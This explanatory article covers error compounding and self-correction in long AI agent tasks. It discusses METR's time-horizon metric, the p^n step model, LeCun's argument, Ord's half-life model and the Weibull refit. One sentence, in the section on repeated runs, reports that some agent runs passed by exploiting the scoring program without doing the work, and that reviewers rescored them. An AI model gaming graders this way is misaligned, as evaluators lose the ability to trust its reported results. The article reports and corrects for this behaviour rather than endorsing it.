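# Error compounding and self-correction in long AI agent tasks

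## AI agents, task length and the time horizon

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text, so developers wrap it in a program called a scaffold, which runs the commands the model writes. For example, the model might start a task with a command that lists the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next output. The model then writes another command based on the result. The cycle repeats until the model submits its work or hits a limit on time or on the amount of text. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds of this kind.

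An agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone checks the outcome, and each one could go wrong. Error compounding is the build-up of this risk over a task, so an agent that rarely makes a mistake on any single action may still fail most of its long tasks. Self-correction reduces the risk of failure. If an agent runs its own code, sees an error message and fixes the fault, the mistake only adds some extra work. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, but researchers disagree about why and about what would stop the decline.

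A step is one unit of work in a task, such as an action, a calculation or a subtask. The analyst chooses where one step ends and the next begins. One analyst may count every command in a debugging session as a step, while another counts only two steps, finding the fault and repairing it. Their figures for accuracy per step will differ even though the agent did the same things. An attempt, or run, is one pass through a task from a fresh start. A success is an attempt whose final result passes the task's test, so an agent can make many mistakes and still succeed if it repairs them all, though leaving even one in the final result usually means failure.

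### Human time as the measure of task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs to complete it. A count of steps is a poor common scale because people can divide the same task into steps differently. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and much of the later argument about how agents fail draws on their data.

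"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" uses 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one minute to around 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended machine learning research problems of about eight hours each. The team wrote the other 66, the one-to-30-second Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), because early language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail everything longer than a minute.

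One of the shortest tasks is a multiple-choice question: "Which file is a shell script?" The options are run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md, and a person needs about three seconds to answer. The question tests a little professional knowledge and involves no loop of action and feedback. A task at the other end of the range takes eight hours. The agent receives a Python program that tests trading strategies on past data and must make it run about 30 times faster by writing custom CUDA kernels, which are small routines for a graphics processor, without breaking any of the program's functions. This requires understanding the existing code, writing the kernels and checking that the faster program still works correctly.

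Kwa and colleagues timed the tasks using more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. For HCAST, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who worked in the same computing environment as the agents while software recorded their screens. They earned bonuses for finishing, and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks, with a timer that stopped when they responded. The human participants in RE-Bench had tried to get the best result they could, so instead of measuring completion times, the researchers set the task length at eight hours and the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

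When several people completed a task, its length is the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people take one hour, one hour and eight hours, the ordinary average is 3 hours 20 minutes, but the geometric mean is the cube root of eight, or two hours. David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that it uses the geometric mean because completion times spread out on a logarithmic scale and a single very slow worker should not dominate the estimate.

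The average leaves out everyone who failed, and many people failed the longer tasks. Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. A task that half the experts failed is presumably harder than the successful experts' times suggest. Rein agreed and said that using the failures well would take more attempts per task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that including the failures raised agents' measured horizons by 28 to 47%. METR had no usable human time for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so the researchers estimated one for each.

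Task length depends even more on whose time is measured. Kwa and colleagues tested real problems from METR's own software projects and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code, because the contractors first had to learn the project. METR's task lengths also reflect a newcomer's time, so a "two-hour task" would take a capable newcomer two hours, while someone who already knew the project might finish it in a fraction of that.

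Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that the time a task takes people doesn't always reflect its difficulty. People who know how to solve a simple differential equation may do it about as quickly as others multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, though the equation is harder in an obvious sense. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. Language models already answer questions that few people can, but they struggle with errands. He said the intuition behind the metric is closer to the number of actions a task requires, which is "very difficult to operationalize". He also named a task that fits this intuition badly, an attack on a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, where knowing the right method matters more than carrying out many actions. Human time is therefore a rough proxy for the number of steps, and applying any theory based on steps requires an assumption about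 how to convert between the two.

### From repeated runs to a time horizon

The agents got the same tools as the people and no prompting tailored to particular tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, and METR now runs each six times. Every run counts as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes, and for tasks with a graded score, the researchers set the passing threshold at human level. Half-finished work therefore usually counts as a fail, which affects the longest tasks most. Reviewers also look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore them.

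METR uses these results to fit a curve for each agent that gives its predicted chance of success at every task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through a chosen success rate. METR's page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports time horizons for predicted success rates of 50% and 80%. "Time horizon" without a percentage means the 50% time horizon.

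Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. One HCAST task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. It takes people 56 minutes, which is very close to the 50% horizon, so the model's predicted chance of success is roughly even. Another task, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes people nine minutes. That is shorter than the 80% horizon, so the predicted chance is above 80%. The eight-hour graphics-processor task is about eight times as long as the 50% horizon, so the model should usually fail at it.

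The gap between the two horizons is wide for other models too. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, tdo (2025) noted that METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and only 25 minutes for 80%. People who need dependable work would care about even higher success rates, but those are hard to measure. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, almost none of them faulty. If broken tasks limited every agent's score to 98%, the calculated 99% horizon would be zero for every agent.

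### Common misreadings

The hours in METR's "time horizon" are the time a task takes humans, and they indicate how difficult the task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. They look up less, and they often write in one go code that a person would build up by trial and error. This complicates the theory of compounding errors, because an agent may need far fewer actions for a two-hour task than the human whose two hours define it.

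A horizon of eight hours applies to tasks like the ones METR tested, not to all work that takes a person eight hours. Those tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The tasks are also unusually tidy. Kwa and colleagues scored them on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered the agents' success rate by roughly 8 percentage points beyond what task length predicted.

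Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 and included work that calls for judgment. One assignment was to design an AI evaluation that METR could use. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Automatic scoring, which was possible for most of METR's earlier tasks, could not have shown this.

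The remaining confusion is about what makes a task long. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or copies of a model could work on them in parallel. The same applies to searching ten million words for a few hidden facts. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The simplest model of compounding errors treats a task as a series of separate steps, each with an independent chance of failure. This describes the thousand problems fairly well, at least if a single wrong answer spoils the whole set, but it fits debugging less well, because an early mistake can make later steps harder or be revealed by them.

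### Why success might fall with length

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the post that introduced the metric, reported that the models of the day succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks of more than about four hours. By November 2026, the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. That figure is less certain than the early ones because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had similarly complained that the previous suite held few very long tasks and that their human times were more often guesses.

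In its 2025 announcement, METR attributed the decline to agents having more trouble stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step. If so, long tasks are hard mainly because they offer more chances to make a mistake, and an agent could finish longer ones by making fewer mistakes or catching the ones it makes. But a longer task may also be more likely to include a step the agent can't do at all, in which case neither taking more care nor trying again would help.

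Repeated runs help distinguish chance slips from failures that depend on the task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its 50% time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would all succeed on only about one task in 64. Chance slips therefore cannot account for all of the failures at that length. Something about the task other than how long it takes a person determines many of the outcomes.

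## How step accuracy determines the length of task an agent can finish

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake, and a simple model can estimate how much this lowers its chance of finishing. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p (its step accuracy), and a single wrong step ruins the result. The agent gets two steps right with probability p × p, and all n with probability pⁿ. With a step accuracy of 99%, it finishes a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

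Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same expression to find how long a task can be before success falls to a required rate s. That length, H, satisfies pᴴ = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For the 50% horizon, s is 0.5 and ln(s) is −0.693. An agent with 90% step accuracy has ln(p) = −0.105, so its horizon is 6.6 steps. It finishes 53% of six-step tasks and 48% of seven-step tasks. The table gives rounded horizons for four step accuracies.

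| Step accuracy (p) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 2 steps | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22 steps | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 223 steps | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 99% |

When step accuracy p is close to 1, ln(p) is approximately −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore lengthens the horizon about tenfold. The same gain in accuracy adds many more steps for an agent that is already reliable. Going from 90% to 90.5% adds less than half a step to the horizon, while going from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps.

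Dividing a task into larger steps doesn't change the length of task an agent can finish. Ten steps at 99% accuracy can be grouped into one step at about 90%, and the horizon is then about seven larger steps, or 70 of the original ones. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* connects steps to METR's measure of task length, the time a task takes people, by assuming that each step takes people equally long.

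The formula also fixes the ratios between horizons at different success rates. Whatever the step accuracy, the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 as long. All the horizons should therefore double at the same pace as agents improve, and METR's 50% and 80% horizons do. Ududec listed this as a puzzle in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk on METR's data, because dependable success might seem much harder to achieve. The formula predicts it if a single step accuracy determines both horizons. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a retitled version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, puts the 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons rather than a third, so success declines more gradually with task length than pⁿ predicts.

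### Exponential growth from shrinking gains

METR's 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If the formula holds, the error rate per step halved about every seven months. An agent that starts at 99% accuracy per step would reach 99.5% after seven months, 99.75% after fourteen and 99.875% after twenty-one. Each gain in accuracy is half the size of the one before, but the horizon still doubles each time, from 69 steps to 138, then 277, then 554.

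Sinha and colleagues conclude from this that tests of short questions are a misleading guide to the value of investing in larger models if customers pay for long pieces of work. Scores on such a test would rise by smaller and smaller amounts, so someone who watched only those scores might decide that larger models are no longer worth their cost, even though the length of task those models can finish would keep doubling.

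The argument holds only if the error rate keeps falling by the same proportion. If accuracy levelled off at 99.9%, the horizon would stop growing at 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues assume constant step accuracy and no self-correction to keep the calculation simple, but in their experiments, accuracy per step fell as the task went on.

### LeCun's argument and its premises

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same formula to argue that language models could not produce long correct outputs at all. He showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" at a New York University debate in March 2023 and repeated the argument in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard. An autoregressive model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. If each token has probability e of taking the text outside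 the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is pⁿ with each token counted as a step. If e is 1%, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and recommended systems that predict the results of possible actions and choose among them.

LeCun accepted that training could make e smaller, but not that it could eliminate the problem. To finish a task of any given length, a model only needs a small enough e. For example, to write 100,000 tokens and be correct half the time, it needs an e of about seven in a million. That is demanding, but the formula doesn't rule it out. The formula therefore doesn't imply a length at which models must fail unless something stops e from falling.

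Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, agrees that the algebra is valid but considers it an open question whether real systems meet its premises. The premises are that errors are independent, the error rate is the same at every position, and a model never recovers from an error.

LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, a 2024 interview. But success can decline as pⁿ even without independence. Ududec multiplies the chances of doing each step well enough, given that all the earlier steps went well. By the chain rule of probability, this product equals the chance of success whether or not errors are independent. If each of these chances is p, the product over n steps is again pⁿ. Success declines more slowly if steps become safer once the earlier ones have gone well,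 and faster if they become riskier. The pⁿ result therefore depends mainly on the assumption of a constant error rate.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that the error rate varies enormously from one token to the next. Grammar and the preceding text almost completely determine most tokens, so models rarely get them wrong. A few "key tokens", such as factual claims and logical connectives, account for most of the risk. The paper cites a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer contains about 90 such tokens. If errors can occur only in those tokens, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the whole answer is correct about 40% of the time. If every token had a 1% chance of being wrong, the answer would be correct about 0.004% of the time.

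That alone slows the decline but leaves it exponential. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, doubling the length of an answer still squares its chance of being correct, from 40% to 16% in this example. Arbuzov and colleagues get a slower decline by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If it grew as the square root of length, a 10,000-token answer would have 100 key tokens and a 37% chance of being correct. If it reached a maximum, further length would not reduce the chance of being correct.

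Arbuzov and colleagues' best support for this assumption is a method that discards 99% of a model's stored context and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy. This result shows that models can do without much of the text, but it doesn't show how the number of risky decisions grows with length. They acknowledge that they argue from other people's findings and have not fitted their curve to data. The assumption may suit a long essay with one central claim better than a long debugging job, in which new decisions keep arising.

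An early objection to the premise that models never recover came from Gwern, in the comments on the 2023 LessWrong post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*. Gwern pointed out that a model that writes out its reasoning can give a wrong answer and then correct it. The chance that the text ends in error then rises and later falls, which cannot happen under (1 − e)ⁿ.

Another commenter replied with a different form of the argument. A model's choice of the next token always differs a little from a human writer's, and the differences accumulate. Relative to typical human writing, the probability that a human would have produced the whole text shrinks exponentially with its length. A model that drifts this far from its training text needs examples of how to recover, but human writing has few examples of recovery from mistakes that only models make. Another participant answered that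 the text needs to make sense, not match human writing token by token. This seems right, since two competent authors also diverge over a long document without either making an error, but it leaves open how well models cope with their own unfamiliar mistakes.

Miranda proposes testing whether measured success rates fit LeCun's formula, (1 − e)ⁿ, or a model that allows recovery. In the recovery model, the text is either on course or off course at each step, and an off-course text has some chance of returning. A checker can create that chance. For example, when Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, rejects a bad step, the language model can go back and try another. If the recovery model fits the measured rates better, LeCun's formula is mathematically correct but describes the wrong system. The useful comparison would then be between language models with and without a checker. Miranda's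 post reports no results from the proposed test.

### Why error rates fall from one model to the next

Horizons have grown exponentially, which neither LeCun's argument nor the replies to it explain. If the step formula is roughly right, the error rate must have fallen by a constant proportion in each period. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) derives this from two trends. Each doubling of training compute, the computing power used to train a model, typically cuts the error rate by about the same proportion (a power law), and developers have increased compute exponentially. The error rate therefore falls exponentially with time, so the horizon rises exponentially.

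Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested whether horizons follow such a power law. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share nearly the same training methods. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose in roughly a straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude. They estimate that it grows as compute to the power 0.454, so doubling compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. Under the step formula, that means cutting the error rate by about 27%. However, they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they do not consider the evidence decisive.

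A power law does not explain why agents improve. In *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, Sourbut (2026) tentatively suggests that the reason is mostly relevant training data. Sourbut treats a task as a random selection of subtasks, and the error rate as the fraction of all possible subtasks that an agent has not learned to do. An agent rarely fails at a subtask if its training included many similar ones. Developers have supplied exponentially growing amounts of data, so if the unlearned fraction falls as a power of the amount of relevant data, the time horizon grows exponentially.

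Here p is the share of subtasks an agent can do, whereas in LeCun's argument it depends on how often a model slips. Under both interpretations, the average success rate over many tasks is pⁿ. GPT-5's results were consistent across repeated runs of some tasks and mixed on others, which suggests that missing skills and slips both cause failures.

If relevant data drives progress, horizons should grow fastest in fields such as software and mathematics, where developers can generate practice problems and check the answers automatically. Skills learned in those fields should carry over only weakly to medical discovery or robotics. Growth should also slow once developers can no longer expand data and compute so quickly, which Sourbut, in May 2026, expected to happen quite soon.

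Whitfill and colleagues similarly predict that if compute growth halves, the growth of horizons will halve too. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, they estimate that agents will reach a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. The November 2026 estimate of about a work week is already ahead of both paths, since doubling every seven months would bring it to a month by early 2028. This is little evidence for or against the predicted slowdown, because projected compute growth slows only from about 2028.

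Another explanation is that developers fix the most common kinds of fault first, because these spoil even short tasks. Rarer faults become worth fixing only when agents attempt tasks long enough for them to matter. Suppose that each kind of fault is 10% less frequent than the kind ranked just above it, and that each release removes the seven most common kinds that remain. The total error rate then drops to 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of its previous value, and the horizon roughly doubles with every release.

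Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described a similar pattern to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025. He called it "a march of nines", in which getting from 90% to 99% reliability takes as much work as getting from 99% to 99.9%, and said that real-world use reveals "pockets of behavior that need patching". He roughly recalled that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. METR's seven-month doubling corresponds to one nine about every 23 months, which is also between two and three in five years, though the match may well be a coincidence.

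The steady doubling depends on how quickly the faults become rarer. Suppose instead that a fault's frequency falls only to a quarter each time its rank doubles, so the hundredth most common fault is a quarter as frequent as the fiftieth. Removing the same number of faults with each release would then add a roughly constant number of steps to the horizon, and growth would be linear. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun described a long tail of this general kind, in which developers can train a model to handle perhaps 80% of what people ask but the remaining questions are too varied to cover.

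If fixing faults drives progress, growth could speed up because each fix might cure more kinds of fault, or because developers might find and repair faults faster, for instance by training models on tasks that a program can grade. A shortage of data would matter only to the extent that it slowed repairs.

The two explanations overlap, because developers often fix a fault by adding training data that covers it. Neither is established, since Sourbut has no measure of how much of the data is relevant, and the fault-fixing calculation assumes its distribution of faults. Neither easily explains the Llama results, either. The larger Llama 3.1 models had longer horizons than the smaller ones, even though Meta trained all three sizes on the same text and the larger ones hadn't gone through several more releases of repairs. Greater size seems to reduce errors even when the data stays the same.

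## The half-life model of agent failure and its revision

The formula pⁿ needs a count of steps, but METR's data give only the time each task takes people. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, adapted the formula to use time instead. His May 2025 essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of task length. Nine months later, another researcher's analysis of METR's data persuaded Ord that this chance probably falls as a task goes on.

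### Survival curves and half-lives

Ord took the mathematics from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. The *Survival Models* chapter in the guide to Stan, a statistics program, uses patients in a two-year trial and components from a factory as examples. A survival curve shows the share of patients still alive, or components still working, after any given time. In Ord's version, task length replaces time and success replaces survival. If an agent passes 70% of one-hour tasks, its survival curve is at 70% at one hour.

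The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. It can be high even at a point where few failures occur. For example, few people die at the age of 105, because few live that long, but someone who reaches 105 has a high chance of dying within the year.

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate never changes. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of task length. This is pⁿ again, with one minute of human time as the step, so the agent gets through t minutes with probability 0.99ᵗ. The chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, which in this case is 69 minutes. Writing H for that length gives

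success = 2^(−t/H)

The 50% time horizon, H, is the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. It is also a half-life, because each additional H of task length halves the chance of success again. The hazard rate per minute is about 0.69 divided by H in minutes, which would be about 1.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its 59-minute horizon.

A process with a constant hazard rate is memoryless, meaning that its chance of failing in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. A thousand-year-old radium atom is no more likely to decay tomorrow than one that formed today. An agent with a ten-hour half-life that has worked for ten hours without failing would still have only an even chance of getting through the next ten. Ord remarked that this would be surprising in something that reasons. One might expect an agent to understand a task better as it works, or to become more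 confused.

As with steps, it makes no difference how the work is divided, so an agent that must get everything right is as likely to complete one 60-minute task as all of six ten-minute ones. The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by carrying on, a question raised by METR's results. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both days' work.

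### What the model implies for reliable work

The half-life determines all the other horizons, as step accuracy did in the earlier formula. The table applies the half-life model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last column shows how long each horizon would take to reach the current 50% horizon if they all doubled every seven months.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
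|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 59 minutes | none |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 19 minutes | 11 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes | 19 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 51 seconds | 43 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5 seconds | 66 months |

Someone who needs an agent to finish hour-long jobs 99% of the time would have to wait more than three and a half years after agents first finished such jobs half the time. Each extra nine of reliability beyond 99% divides the horizon by ten and adds roughly two years to the wait.

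Few of METR's tasks could test the bottom rows of this table, but the 80% row is easy to compare with measurements. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated about 15 minutes, and Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error. Across all the AI models they measured, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is further below the predicted third.

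Ord also plotted exponential curves against METR's success rates for six agents, alongside METR's log-logistic curves. The exponential fit some agents better and others worse, and overall the two fit about equally well. He counted this in favour of the exponential, because it has only one parameter and the log-logistic has two. He did not compare the fits with a formal statistical test, but said that someone should. He claimed only that the hazard rate was roughly constant, and offered this as a baseline from which later work could measure departures.

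Ord explained the pattern by proposing that a long task consists of many subtasks in sequence, and that the agent must succeed at all of them. He took this as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. However, an agent that repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes would also have a constant hazard rate, only a lower one, if the remaining mistakes were equally likely at any point. The exponential shape suggests that unrepaired mistakes occur at a constant rate, but we can't tell from it how many others the agent caught.

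### Why people do not fit the half-life

The same model fitted people badly. In METR's data, the human participants succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to about 25% at three hours, 6% at six hours and 0.4% at twelve, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time at twelve hours.

Ord offered two possible reasons: people may be better than agents at going back to fix failed subtasks, and METR's graph pools people of different ability. To illustrate the second, suppose half the participants have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half six hours. Together they succeed on 48% of 90-minute tasks. If the group had a constant hazard rate, it would then succeed on 23% of three-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds on 36%, because the weaker half rarely succeeds at that length while the stronger half's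 success rate declines slowly. The group's hazard rate therefore appears to fall with task length, although each person's is constant.

Each agent has its own curve in METR's data, so differences in ability between agents cannot distort the curves in this way. Ord acknowledged in a footnote that differences between tasks still can, because some tasks may be easier for an agent than others that take people just as long.

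### The Weibull curve

Hamilton (2026) wondered whether larger AI models become more robust over long tasks, much as large animals became more resistant to cancer. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, so if every cell carried the same risk, whales would die of cancer long before old age. They don't, probably because large animals evolved better ways to correct errors in their cells. He also found a constant hazard rate implausible, since a person's risk of death is high in infancy, low for decades, and high again in old age.

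The usual way to let the hazard rate change is the Weibull curve, which adds one number, the shape k:

success = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

When t equals H, t/H is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so success on a task of length H is 50% for any k. H is therefore still the 50% time horizon. The shape parameter k determines how quickly success falls on either side of H. When k is 1, the formula reduces to Ord's half-life model.

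The hazard rate under this curve is proportional to t^(k−1), so doubling the task length multiplies it by 2^(k−1). With each doubling, the hazard rate drops by 24% if k is 0.6 and rises by 41% if k is 1.5. Hamilton compares a k above 1 to a car part wearing out. A k below 1 describes things that are most likely to fail early and tend to last if they don't, such as products with manufacturing faults.

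### Hamilton's refit of METR's data

Hamilton fitted the Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve to METR's results for each model and for the human participants. He compared the two curves using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that favours a close fit and penalises extra adjustable parameters. He also fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates all the AI models together so that the estimates for those with little data are based partly on data from the rest. He calculated the margin of error for each k by repeatedly resampling the attempts and refitting the curve. Resampling whole tasks gave similar results.

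Every AI model he tested had a k below 1. The leading models had values between about 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a k of about 0.37. The human figure fits the measurements that had conflicted with Ord's model. A Weibull curve with a k of 0.37 and a 50% success rate at an hour and a half gives 22% at twelve hours, and the observed rate was more than 20%.

METR's published horizons give similar values of k for agents. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the Weibull formula gives a k of about 0.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% and 50% horizons of 15 and 59 minutes give 0.83, and GPT-5's horizons of 25 and 137 minutes give 0.67. These conversions are rough because METR calculated both horizons from its own curve, but they show that k is low because agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant hazard rate would predict, given how well they do on long ones.

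Hamilton interprets the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an agent continues to fail at random at a higher rate throughout. He suggests that people are better than agents at correcting their errors.

Hamilton found no link between k and model size. More capable models had a lower hazard rate overall, but it didn't fall any faster with task length. He describes this as a result about size, but one of his charts compares the models by accuracy, so it may be safer to say that k has not changed as models have become more capable. He thought the result was important because it would mean that making models bigger lowers their failure rate without giving them whatever makes the human curve so flat. He also warned against relying on it too heavily, because the fit has to estimate two related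 numbers from limited data, and the early models failed so soon that their results hardly constrain k. He thinks GPT-2's value is probably uninterpretable.

The Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve fitted the data about equally well. Each fitted seven models better than the other, though the log-logistic did slightly better in the hierarchical analysis. Hamilton reran the analysis on 3 February 2026, after METR released new data, and got much the same result.

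METR (2026) also tested the Weibull curve in a March note on how much its horizon estimates depend on the choice of curve. It removed one family of related tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well the curve predicted results on the removed tasks. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's standard curve, and both did slightly worse than a version of the standard curve that gives all models the same steepness. Estimating a separate steepness for each model seems to add more noise than information, which fits Hamilton's finding that k barely differs between models.

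### One agent under different hazard rates

For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, the chance of completing a 20-hour task depends on k. The task is twice as long as the horizon, so if k is 1, the chance is 2^(−2), or 25%. If k is 0.6, the chance is 2^(−2^0.6), which is about 2^(−1.52), or 35%. The table gives the results for other task lengths and includes a column for the human value of k.

| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
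|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% horizon | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 28 min |
| 99% horizon | 9 min | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

A lower k raises the success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. On a 40-hour task, the agent with k at 0.6 succeeds more than three times as often as the one with k at 1. But its 99% horizon is about half a minute instead of nine minutes, which makes it far worse for someone who needs near-certainty. Which value of k is better depends on how serious the consequences of a failed attempt are.

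The formulas extrapolate beyond the data to reach the 0.4 seconds in the last column. METR's shortest tasks take a person about a second, so none of its tasks could confirm or refute the figure. It comes from a curve whose shape depends mainly on human participants' results on much longer tasks.

A falling hazard rate also means that the agent is no longer memoryless. After ten hours without a failure on a 20-hour task, the agent with k at 1 has a 50% chance of finishing, while the agent with k at 0.6 has a 70% chance. A company that could check an agent's work halfway through would then have good reason to let a successful run continue, provided that the hazard rate falls during a task and doesn't just differ between tasks.

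The shape of the survival curve also affects how far the hazard rate must fall to lengthen the horizon. If k is 1, the hazard rate must halve for the horizon to double. If k is 0.6, it needs to fall by only 34% at every length, and halving it would make the horizon 3.2 times as long. Cutting the hazard rate by some factor lengthens all horizons by the same factor only if the hazard rate is constant, but Ord wrote in his 2025 essay that it does so whatever the shape of the survival curve.

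METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at matching rates, which suggests that k has stayed roughly constant from one generation of models to the next, as Hamilton found. The matching growth is not evidence for a constant hazard rate in particular, because under a Weibull curve the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon whenever k is constant. The two would also double together if k stayed at 0.6.

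### Ord's change of view

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard rate because the Weibull shape parameter k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him. The exponential is a special case of the Weibull curve, so the Weibull can always fit at least as well.

METR gave the models largely the same tasks, which makes that consistency weaker evidence, since anything about the tasks that flattens the curve would flatten it for every model. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length could flatten the curve even if the hazard rate were constant or rising within each task.

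Mistakes in the task lengths would have a similar effect. When no human completion time was available for a task, a researcher guessed its length. METR estimates that about 80% of these guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. Recording some four-hour tasks as one-hour tasks would lower k, because agents would appear to fail too often at one hour. Recording some three-hour tasks as ten-hour tasks would also lower k, because agents would appear to succeed too often at ten hours.

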